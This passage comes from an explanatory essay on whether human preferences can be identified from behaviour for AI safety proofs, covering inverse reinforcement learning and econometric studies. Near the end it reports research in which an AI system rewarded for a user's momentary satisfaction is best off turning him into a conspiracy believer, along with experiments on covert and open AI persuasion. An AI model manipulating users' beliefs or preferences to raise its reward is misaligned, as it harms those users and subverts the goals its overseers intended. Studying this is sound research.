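Even Rust's demand curve for engines depends on an assumption of this sort. If the cost of replacing an engine could vary with its mileage, the data would not identify the effect of a percentage rise in that cost, for example from an increase in mechanics' wages. Rust could draw the curve because he assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and set the running cost of a newly installed engine to zero.

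Some specifications limit harm to people, and checking them requires predicting how a policy will affect people's welfare as well as what they will do. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that data can identify behaviour under a new policy without identifying how much better or worse off people will be. When the policy adds known amounts to payoffs, the data identify both.

### Equal fits, opposite predictions

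Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how much models that fit the same behaviour equally well can differ. In each period the firm decides whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active carries a fixed cost of 5.5 a period, and leaving yields a scrap value of 10. Operating profits rise and fall with demand. An analyst who sees the firm's choices and operating profits cannot recover all three numbers, so analysts usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

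With the scrap value at zero, the estimated entry cost comes out at −0.5, as if somebody paid the firm to enter. With the fixed cost at zero, the entry cost comes out at 113.5 and the scrap value at 120. Both fitted models reproduce the firm's choices exactly. The following figures give the chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low:

| Policy | True firm | Model with scrap value at zero | Model with fixed cost at zero |
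|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

A 10% entry subsidy and a flat subsidy of 0.9 are equal for the true firm, whose entry cost is 9. In a model with a negative entry cost, the 10% subsidy becomes a tax, so the model predicts less entry. In the model with inflated costs, the 10% subsidy is so large that the firm repeatedly leaves the market and re-enters to collect it.

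The second application uses records of American farmland from 2008 to 2013. Each year the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. The payoffs include the costs of switching from one use to another, and Scott (2013) had assumed that the part of these costs tied to leaving a field without crops was zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced that assumption with data on the sale prices of fields. If a field's price equals its value to an owner, it directly measures V, which choices alone cannot determine. With the prices included, a statistical test rejected the assumption that these costs were zero. The new estimates also rest on an assumption, about how land markets work, but unlike the earlier one it is supported by data.

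Both versions of the farm model give the same long-run response to crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But they give opposite predictions for a rise in the cost of replanting a field that grew crops the year before, which stands in for a fertiliser tax. The version with zeros predicts 32% more cropland, and the version with land prices predicts 16% less. Leaving land fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser. The version with zeros leaves out this benefit, so the tax works like a subsidy in that version.

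The agreement on 0.57 follows from how the farm model describes payoffs. The model splits each payoff into a switching cost, which depends on how long the field has been without crops, and the market return multiplied by a coefficient. Returns varied over the period and no single farmer influences them, so the data identify the coefficient even though they do not identify the switching costs. Assumptions about the form of payoffs can also make predictions possible when part of the transition process changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that behaviour is still identified when a policy changes how an outside condition, such as market demand, evolves, if the analyst has measured that condition's effect on payoffs. When they changed the pattern of demand facing the simulated firm, the true model and both fitted models gave the same chance of entry, 87.0%.

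By the same reasoning, old data might be enough to predict how commuters would respond to an algorithm that sets fares in a new way, if fares varied in the past and no single commuter affects them. The data would not usually be enough if the system reacts to what each commuter does. Even in the first case, the prediction is reliable only if the assumed form of the payoffs is correct, which the old data can only partly test.

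### Reusing a learned reward in a new environment

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often hope to learn a person's reward function in one environment and use it in another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how ambiguous the learned reward function is. If people choose according to the logit formula, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. In a new environment, those reward functions may produce different rankings.

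In their analysis a reward may depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action, as the cost of a near miss does at the junction. Let τ₁ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes of an action in the old environment and τ₂ the probabilities in the new one, and let R list the reward for each outcome. Behaviour in the old environment can reveal at most the average reward τ₁ · R. Skalse and Abate ask whether some R has that average and also has any average one cares to name in the new environment:

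τ₁ · R = the average in the old environment

τ₂ · R = any number at all

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so this pair of equations always has a solution. Wherever the two environments differ, the learned reward is therefore unconstrained in the new one.

The junction is the smallest possible case. The car either gives way or does not, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) in the old traffic and (1, 0) in the new. The reward for pulling out is g if the car gives way and g − c if it does not. The old traffic fixes the average of these two rewards at −2, but the expected reward in the new traffic is g, which can still take any value.

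Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square diagonally up and to the right, or the square diagonally down and to the right. The average reward is 1 if each square gives 1, and also if the square straight ahead gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. If the rewards for the other directions follow the same pattern, the agent behaves identically under both schemes. If the grid stops being slippery, so that every step goes where the agent aims, it heads right under one scheme and left under the other.

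They also prove that the worst possible error is as large for two environments that barely differ as for two that differ greatly. This matters less in practice, because a small change in probabilities can have a large effect only if some rewards are enormous. Suppose the analyst at the junction assumes that c is at most 10. If cars go from giving way 50% of the time to 55%, the share of drivers pulling out must lie between 11.9% and 18.2%, which is still within the specification. If they go from 50% to 100%, the same assumption leaves a range from 11.9% to 95.3%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a reward learned in one environment carries over approximately to environments close to it, provided the analyst can limit how large the rewards may be. A developer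 could use this result by changing the AI policy in small steps and gathering new data after each.

### Watching people in a second environment

More data from the same traffic cannot separate the three pairs of payoffs, but data from different traffic can. Suppose there is a second town where cars give way 75% of the time, and its drivers have the same g and c as those in the first:

| Gain g | Loss c | Share pulling out in the second town | Share pulling out if the car always gives way |
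|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 4 | 26.9% | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 18.2% | 26.9% |

An analyst who finds that 37.8% of drivers pull out in the second town can work out that g is 1 and c is 6, and so predict 73.1% for the new car before anyone has tried it. The verifier can use the same count to check the 20% limit. If more than about 15.5% of drivers pull out in the second town, the model implies that a car that always gives way will break the limit.

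For dynamic models, the general condition comes from the formula that expressed payoffs in terms of V. Each environment supplies its own version of the formula, with its own unknown values V₁ and V₂. The payoffs are the same in both environments, so the two versions must agree for every state and action. This gives AX equations for 2X unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every payoff changes nobody's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two environments identify the payoffs up to this constant if and only if

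rank [ I − βFₐ¹ , I − βFₐ² ] = 2X − 1

where the blocks for all the actions a stand one above another in a single matrix, and F¹ and F² hold the transition probabilities of the two environments. The rank is the number of independent equations.

Rolland and colleagues show that some models can never meet the condition. If a state variable changes independently of people's actions, as the weather does, the payoffs cannot be identified from behaviour in any number of environments. Prediction may still be possible, because a payoff that depends only on the weather is the same for every action and so doesn't affect choices as long as nobody can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third, even though the payoffs remain unidentified.

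A more serious difficulty is that the rank condition is all or nothing. Environments that are almost identical can satisfy it, and a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make it appear to hold when it does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions, where the person wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect on where they end up. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is. Yet an analyst could recover a reward with the wrong sign, under which the person wants to avoid state 1, because the recorded behaviour is almost optimal for that reward too. In a third environment, where actions matter a great deal, the optimal behaviour under that reward is nearly the opposite of what the person would do.

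The junction example has the same weakness. Suppose g is 1, c is 6, and the analyst knows the first town's share exactly and watches 1,000 drivers in a second town. The 95% confidence interval for the share when the other car always gives way runs from about 68% to 78% if cars in the second town give way 75% of the time, but from about 33% to 94% if they give way 55% of the time. Data from the second town identify g and c in both cases, but a small error in the measured share changes the estimate of g about nine times as much at 55% as at 75%.

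Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how different two environments are. Their bound on the error in a new environment shrinks as the angle grows and as the recovered reward comes closer to making the observed behaviour optimal. The bound is far too loose to use in a safety proof. For a logit model with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs no larger than the scale of the shocks, two of its factors alone multiply the error by about two trillion. This is a worst-case bound, and the authors leave open whether better constants are possible.

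If the choice of environments matters this much, an analyst should choose them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing so. The learner can ask to see a person act in any environment on a fixed list. It first goes through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add most to what it has learned. For environments on the list, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and after the first pass the rate does not depend on the list's length. For other environments, part of the error may never go away, because it concerns aspects of the reward that behaviour in the listed environments does not reveal.

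Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. With a list of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the list was after 100. This version often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A person in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that they value all the reachable squares equally. In another test, the learners saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten very unequal environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. The largest loss was 0.126 for the version that skipped the first phase, 0.196 for cycling through the list and 0.244 for staying in a single environment. All these environments are small, with at most 49 states. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the main results assume that the analyst knows how reliably the person picks the better option.

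On a road, choosing an environment means choosing an AI policy and trying it on real drivers. The blocked mazes suggest that the most informative policies may not be ones anyone would want to deploy. At the junction, the most informative policies are those that differ most from the old traffic, including always giving way. A developer who wants to learn safely about a car that always gives way has to try an intermediate policy, such as the second town's 75%, and use the model to extrapolate from there.

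That extrapolation depends on drivers in the two towns having the same payoffs. If drivers in the second town are in slightly more of a hurry, with a g of 1.25 instead of 1, the analyst will attribute their extra boldness to the cars and predict 81.8% for the first town, where the true figure is 73.1%. A third town can sometimes expose the mistake. In the model, the log odds of pulling out rise linearly with the probability that cars give way, and three towns are enough to check this. If the points are not on a line, drivers may differ between towns or may misjudge how often cars give way, and the analyst cannot tell which from the shares alone.

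## Can preferences be told apart from beliefs and mistakes?

The comparison between towns works only if drivers know how often the cars around them give way. If they may be wrong about it, the same behaviour can come from different mixtures of preferences and beliefs. Suppose the analyst knows that the gain g from getting away sooner is 1, but knows neither the loss c from a near miss nor what drivers believe:

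| Loss c | Believed chance that a car gives way | Share pulling out | Share once drivers believe the chance is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 50% |

Drivers in the top row correctly judge how likely cars are to stop and dread a near miss, while drivers in the bottom row mind a near miss less but think cars are less likely to stop than they are. If both groups were certain that a car would stop, 73.1% of each would pull out, but they behave differently when they are uncertain.

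The analyst cannot tell which group they are watching by visiting more towns. Suppose that drivers everywhere have a g of 1 and a c of 4 but underestimate the chance that a car gives way by 0.25. Then 11.9% pull out where cars give way half the time, and 26.9% where they give way 75% of the time. An analyst who assumes these drivers' beliefs are correct will conclude that g is 0 and take the drivers to be polite when they are pessimistic. The log odds lie on a straight line however many towns the analyst visits, so the data don't reveal the error. For a car that always gives way, the analyst predicts that 50% will pull out, which is right as long as drivers still underestimate the chance by 0.25. If the developer advertises that the car always gives way, and drivers believe it, 73.1% will pull out.

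The same confusion arises in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two kinds of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. Two of those four care only about their own money, and offer half because they expect lower offers to be rejected too often.

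Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming rational expectations. Manski finds this implausible in most settings. Young people deciding whether to go to college must estimate how much they would earn with a degree, and labour economists with far more data still disagree about that. The wrong assumption can also badly distort the estimated preferences. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate their future earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

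### Asking people what they expect

Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. Economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s. The American Health and Retirement Study, for example, asks people to give the percent chance that they will live to 75.

*Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) describes a model in which people save for retirement without knowing what pension rules will apply when they retire. Someone who saves a lot may be patient, or may expect the government to cut pensions. Data on the pension people expect help separate the two explanations. At the junction, the analyst could ask waiting drivers how likely the next car is to give way. If they say 25% and g is 1, then c is 4.

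People's answers may not reveal what they think, and they may not have a precise probability in mind. Manski suggests letting them give a range. If drivers say "between 25% and 50%", c lies between 4 and 6, and the predicted share at a believed chance of 0.75 lies between 37.8% and 50%. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the data and choosing the prediction whose worst possible error is smallest. Here that prediction is 43.9%, which is off by at most 6.1 points. If that error is too large for the purpose, the analyst needs more data. A verifier checking an upper limit would use 50%.

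A harder problem is that a survey taken today measures beliefs about today's cars. Koşar and O'Dea point out that unless a model includes how people form their expectations, it holds those expectations fixed in every counterfactual. If drivers at the junction keep the beliefs they reported in the survey, the structural model predicts that 11.9% will pull out in front of a car that always gives way. The fitted decision rule predicted the same share, so the structural model would be no improvement. The analyst could instead ask drivers what they would do in front of such a car, but would then be relying on them to predict their own behaviour.

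### Wants and errors

Drivers can also know the odds and still choose badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person in more environments does not remove this ambiguity.

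An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed behaviour regardless |
| 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
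| −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any program that contains a correct planner and reward function can also generate the person's behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and these three explanations add only a few lines to that description. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation can be short.

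All three absurd explanations predict that 11.9% of drivers at the junction will pull out in front of a car that always gives way, because they refer only to what drivers have done before. They restate the fitted decision rule in terms of preferences. Data from a second town would rule them out in this form, but it would not rule out a planner that lists one behaviour for each town and doesn't specify what drivers do under the next AI policy.

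Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic explanation from its reverse, in which the person hates everything they seem to want and the planner consistently picks the worst option. This doesn't affect a verifier that only has to predict behaviour, because both explanations imply the same choices in every environment. But if the specification limits harm to people, the reversed explanation would count each near miss as a benefit.

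Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These assumptions can support a prediction only if they link preferences to behaviour in a way that still holds under the new AI policy. Assuming that drivers dislike near misses is enough to rule out the mirror image. Measuring people's errors requires more, because the analyst needs situations in which some other source reveals what people want.

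*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested three methods of estimating bidders' values from their bids. In the experiment, 120 people, in groups of five, bid for simulated advertising slots in one auction a second for 25 minutes. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value per click, from 21 to 45 coins, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best single bid would have earned them, but players with the lowest value lost more than half of what they could have earned because they kept bidding too high. In the auction format that search engines commonly use, all three methods therefore overestimated the values of the low-value players. One overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

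An analyst who knows the size of such a bias can correct for it. Doing so substantially improved Nisan and Noti's estimates, although they had calculated the corrections from the same players. For a safety proof, the cause of the bias matters more. Low values were assigned at random, so the players who got them bid badly because of their position, not because they were worse reasoners to begin with. An AI policy that puts people at a disadvantage might likewise change how well they choose, and their error rate would then not be policy-invariant.

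### When the model of error is wrong

Most work in inverse reinforcement learning reduces human error to a single number, the rationality parameter ρ, which multiplies the values in the logit formula:

P(a | s) = exp ρQ(s, a) / Σ exp ρQ(s, a′)

At ρ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as ρ grows they pick the best action more reliably. The junction calculations have used ρ = 1. If ρ were 2 and both g and c were half as large, every prediction would stay the same, so ρ cannot be determined from choices separately from g and c. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves more generally that an analyst who assumes the wrong ρ still learns a reward function that correctly ranks all ways of behaving. Under the logit model, this is the only kind of error that still guarantees an exactly correct ranking, and under a model in which people always choose the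 best action, no error does.

The result applies when ρ is wrong but constant. Suppose instead that drivers pay less attention once automated cars are common, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.5. The share who pull out in front of a car that always gives way then falls from 73.1% to 62.2%. The share who pull out in front of an assertive car that gives way one time in five rises from 2.2% to 13.0%, and most of those drivers will have a near miss. A verifier therefore needs a limit on how far ρ can move, and an AI system may have to re-estimate ρ during operation.

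Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an analyst whose discount factor and transition process are nearly right can still learn a reward function that is far from right. They had presumed otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all ways of behaving identically. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the transition process, the distance between the learned and true reward functions can reach about 0.5, at which point the two are almost unrelated.

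Potential shaping adds and subtracts values of a potential function Φ, and these cancel only at the discount factor the analyst assumed. If the assumed factor is 0.90 and the true factor is 0.91, the remainder is 0.01 times the expected Φ of the next state, which is small only if Φ is small.

Small errors in the measured behaviour can distort the inferred preferences even more, because a person who hardly cares which action they take behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite, equally weak preferences.

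When a person is mistaken about the AI policy, they plan with one set of probabilities while the analyst assumes another, which is a case of a wrong transition process. But these theorems describe the worst case over all possible payoffs, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the payoffs might avoid it. At the junction, with g fixed at 1, suppose drivers believe that cars give way 55% of the time and the analyst assumes 50%. The analyst then predicts 37.8% at a believed chance of 0.75, where the true figure is 33.9%. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in Skalse and Abate's longer treatment of the subject, also give some encouragement. A wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the learned reward function, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

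### Learning what the AI system does

Rational expectations leave out the period in which drivers are still finding out what the new car does. Suppose that each of them starts with a belief of 0.5, held as firmly as if it rested on ten encounters, and updates it by counting how often they see the car give way:

| Times the driver has seen the car give way | Believed chance | Share pulling out |
|---|---|---|
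| 0 | 0.5 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 21.3% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 37.8% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 59.9% |
| 90 | 0.95 | 66.8% |

The share breaks the specification's 20% limit after three sightings. It would take 26 sightings if drivers' initial belief were as firm as a hundred encounters would make it. The old traffic does not show which figure is closer to the truth, because drivers' beliefs were not changing then. Drivers may also learn unevenly, since one who always waits may never discover that the car would have stopped.

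Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, avoid specifying beliefs at all. They assume only that people learn well enough to have little regret, which is the difference between what a person earned on average and what the best single action, repeated throughout, would have earned. For every fixed action a, a person with regret of at most ε satisfies

average payoff received ≥ average payoff from always taking a − ε

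The analyst then looks for all pairs of a preference and an ε consistent with the person's record. Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of bids on Microsoft's Bing search engine by nine advertisers who changed their bids often. Almost 30% of the advertisements fitted the assumption with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret that could explain the bids ranged fairly evenly up to 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. They took this as a sign that many of the bids were still part of a learning process. Assuming that these advertisers already knew what they faced would have been wrong for much of the data.

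Low regret is little help in predicting what a person will do next. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) explain in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* that the analyst also needs the person's learning rule. In their main model, an advertiser moves each bid in the direction that would have improved the last result, and the analyst estimates the step size from past bids. They tested the model on two weeks of data from thousands of Bing advertisers. It predicted bids about as well as standard machine learning when conditions were stable, and significantly better when the market shifted. It also predicted bids better than a model in which advertisers always respond perfectly to the latest competition. Drivers, however, get nothing like the regular reports advertisers receive on what other bids would have earned.

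The learning period matters most when an AI system becomes less accommodating than people expect. Suppose the drivers in the last row of the table, who have seen the car give way 90 times, meet it after a software update that makes it give way only half the time. At first, 66.8% of them pull out, and 33.4% of encounters end in a near miss. Once they have learned the new policy, these figures fall to 11.9% and 6.0%. A proof that assumes rational expectations would certify the 6.0% near-miss rate. If these drivers keep counting as before, they need about 340 more observations before the share pulling out falls below 20%.

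Assuming a limit on regret gives some protection here without any model of beliefs. After the update, pulling out loses a driver 2 on average and waiting loses nothing, leaving taste shocks aside. A driver whose average regret over 1,000 encounters is at most 0.1 can therefore pull out at most 50 times. But all 50 could come in the first week, so the assumption limits the total harm but not the harm on any given day. The assumption may also be false, since the drivers who learn by counting would pull out more than 50 times before their share fell below 20%.

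A developer can shorten the learning period by making the AI policy visible, such as with a light on the car that shows whether it will stop. Visibility can also make prediction easier. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, study when an analyst can extrapolate observed behaviour directly, without estimating preferences. In games with a single equilibrium, the analyst can do this if the policy changes only the parts of the payoffs that everyone can observe and keeps those parts within the range of past data. A light meets the first condition only if drivers understand and trust it.

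Until the developer can show that drivers have learned the new policy, the proof has to hold for every belief they might have while learning it. At this junction, that means every value from 0.5 to 1. Drivers reach the worst belief for the 20% limit last when the cars become more courteous, but they start with it after the software update.

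## Do preferences stay the same when the AI system acts on people?

So far, only the drivers' beliefs and attention have responded to the AI policy. The gain g and the loss c have mostly stayed fixed, as a structural model requires. An AI system could break this assumption by changing the situations people live in, which may change what they want. It could also persuade people by talking to them.

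### Institutions that shape preferences

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed the evidence that markets, jobs and other economic institutions shape what people want. Institutions also change incentives, so a change in behaviour does not prove a change in preferences. Bowles therefore asks whether the change in behaviour carries over to other situations.

Much of the evidence fails this test. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, one player proposed how to split ten dollars with another. Proposers offered significantly less when they had won their role in a quiz and the instructions called the game an exchange. Bowles takes such results to mean that a market setting brings out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of. A structural model can account for this by including the setting as part of the situation.

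An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to showing a real change. Groups of five played eight rounds of a game in which each player could contribute to a common pot. In the standard version, a selfish player contributes nothing. In a modified version, a random assignment of payoffs made it in everyone's own interest to contribute fully. All the groups then played seven rounds of the standard version. Among groups that could talk before each round, those that had played the modified version contributed significantly less, and they reported thinking less about fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that players in the modified game never faced an ethical dilemma, so they learned nothing about handling one.

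Drivers who meet only cars that always give way may be in a similar position, because they get through the junction whether or not they are considerate. If they lose the habit of being considerate, g rises and may still be higher when they next meet a human driver.

Work seems to have lasting effects too. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics, a result that was significant in eight of the nine groups. In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that market competition encouraged opportunism and made people care less about others.

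Bowles concedes that little of the evidence he reviews would convince a confirmed sceptic. Most of it also gives only the direction of an effect, so an analyst at the junction would learn that g may rise, but not whether to allow for a rise of 0.1 or 3.

### Parameters that drift

Macroeconomists have tested invariance more directly. Many central banks use structural models of the whole economy, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, to compare policies. Schorfheide explains in *Comment* that this use assumes that the parameters for preferences and technology, and the process that generates economic shocks, do not change when policy changes. He was discussing a 2007 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez, who estimated a DSGE model on American data while letting its parameters drift over time. They found strong evidence of drift. In particular, the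 parameters that describe how often firms change their prices moved with inflation.

The likely reason is that these parameters were not primitives. Models of this type often give each firm a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter. Real firms decide when to change prices, and they have more reason to do so when inflation is high, which depends partly on the central bank. The Lucas critique applied because a decision rule had been modelled as a constraint.

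Estimated preferences can also change when people's actual preferences have not. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity and the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy whose households differ in wealth and earnings and cannot insure themselves against a fall in their own productivity. They generated data under several fiscal policies and fitted a model that treats the whole population as one representative household. This household's estimated preferences changed with the policy because total work and spending depend on how wealth and earnings are spread across households, which the fitted model leaves out. A later version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, reports that the resulting errors in predicted policy effects were large compared with the model's intervals for parameter uncertainty.

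The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose that c is 6 for everyone, but about 40% of drivers are bold, with a g of 2, and the rest are cautious, with a g of −1. An analyst who knows c but assumes that all drivers are alike will estimate a different g under each AI policy:

| Chance that cars give way | Share pulling out | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 29.6% | 0.64 |
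| 1 | 51.6% | 0.06 |

The analyst predicts from the old traffic that 73.1% of people will pull out in front of a car that always gives way, but the true figure is 51.6%. Modelling bold and cautious people separately would remove the drift in the estimate, but Chang and colleagues note that including such differences is not always feasible. The analyst therefore can't conclude from a changed estimate that people's tastes have changed.

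### When the AI system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of an AI system's decisions to cover influence on people. Alongside the outside situation s, the model contains the person's cognitive state, here written m, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events. The AI system's action b can change both:

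T(s′, m′ | s, m, b)

T gives the probability of each new situation and cognitive state. The reward for an event also depends on m, so the same person may rate the same event differently before and after the AI system has influenced them.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates this at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If training rewards the system for Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to influence him. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that only inaction is optimal in many settings.

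A verifier that only needs to predict behaviour can include the cognitive state m in the situation if T is known. A specification that limits harm to people must also define which of Bob's preferences count, which is harder. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the cognitive state to the situation does not answer this question.

Their cognitive state combines preferences, beliefs and emotions. A structural model has to separate them, because learning the truth may remove a false belief but not a new taste. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much like Bob's on 3,996 Americans. Each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and later corrections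 reversed the increase. Here the AI system changed beliefs, so a model with fixed preferences could describe the result.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Other experiments recorded attitudes or actions, which are harder to interpret. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The comparison group talked to an AI system about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

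Agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs about its effects and views about what matters, and the study did not measure the two separately. The evidence on how the persuasion worked suggests that it mainly changed beliefs. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited the systems to human speed and length, they made about 12, and their advantage over the debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, so the new beliefs were not necessarily true.

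The fourth study measured actual donations to charity. After talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The system was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which again suggests that it worked by changing beliefs. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. By Bowles's test, there is no sign that people had acquired a lasting taste for giving, although the study could have missed a small one.

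Attitudes may also predict actions poorly. An earlier paper from the same group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), measured AI persuasion's effects on both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that the two effects can be uncorrelated. An analyst who infers a change in g from a questionnaire could therefore be wrong about what drivers will do.

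These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used an unmodified chatbot. Another used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

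The open conversation clearly changed attitudes, but the result does not show whether it did so by changing beliefs or preferences. The covert chatbot hardly changed attitudes at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. The eight-week result is encouraging for a safety proof, but it is an average for one kind of covert policy, so it does not bound the effect on the most susceptible users or the effect of a system that raises the topic itself.

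An AI system can also change behaviour while leaving beliefs and preferences much as they were. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans. Some received information about past inflation, some talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, some got both and some got neither. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation and understanding of economics largely the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. A structural model that assumes people always know their best action would wrongly attribute the effect of such advice to a change in preferences.

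### Modelling how tastes change

Economists usually respond to such evidence by modelling how preferences change. They argue that tastes may vary with policy, but the process that forms them has its own parameters, which may be fixed. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* takes this approach to attitudes to risk, which people in its model form through exposure to market risks. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the corresponding process is the part of T that governs the cognitive state.

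Bowles offers a process for a whole population. Suppose that a share p of drivers are courteous and the rest are pushy, and that new drivers pick up one habit or the other, partly by copying the majority and partly by noticing which habit pays. The shares stop changing when

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = payoff to pushy drivers − payoff to courteous drivers

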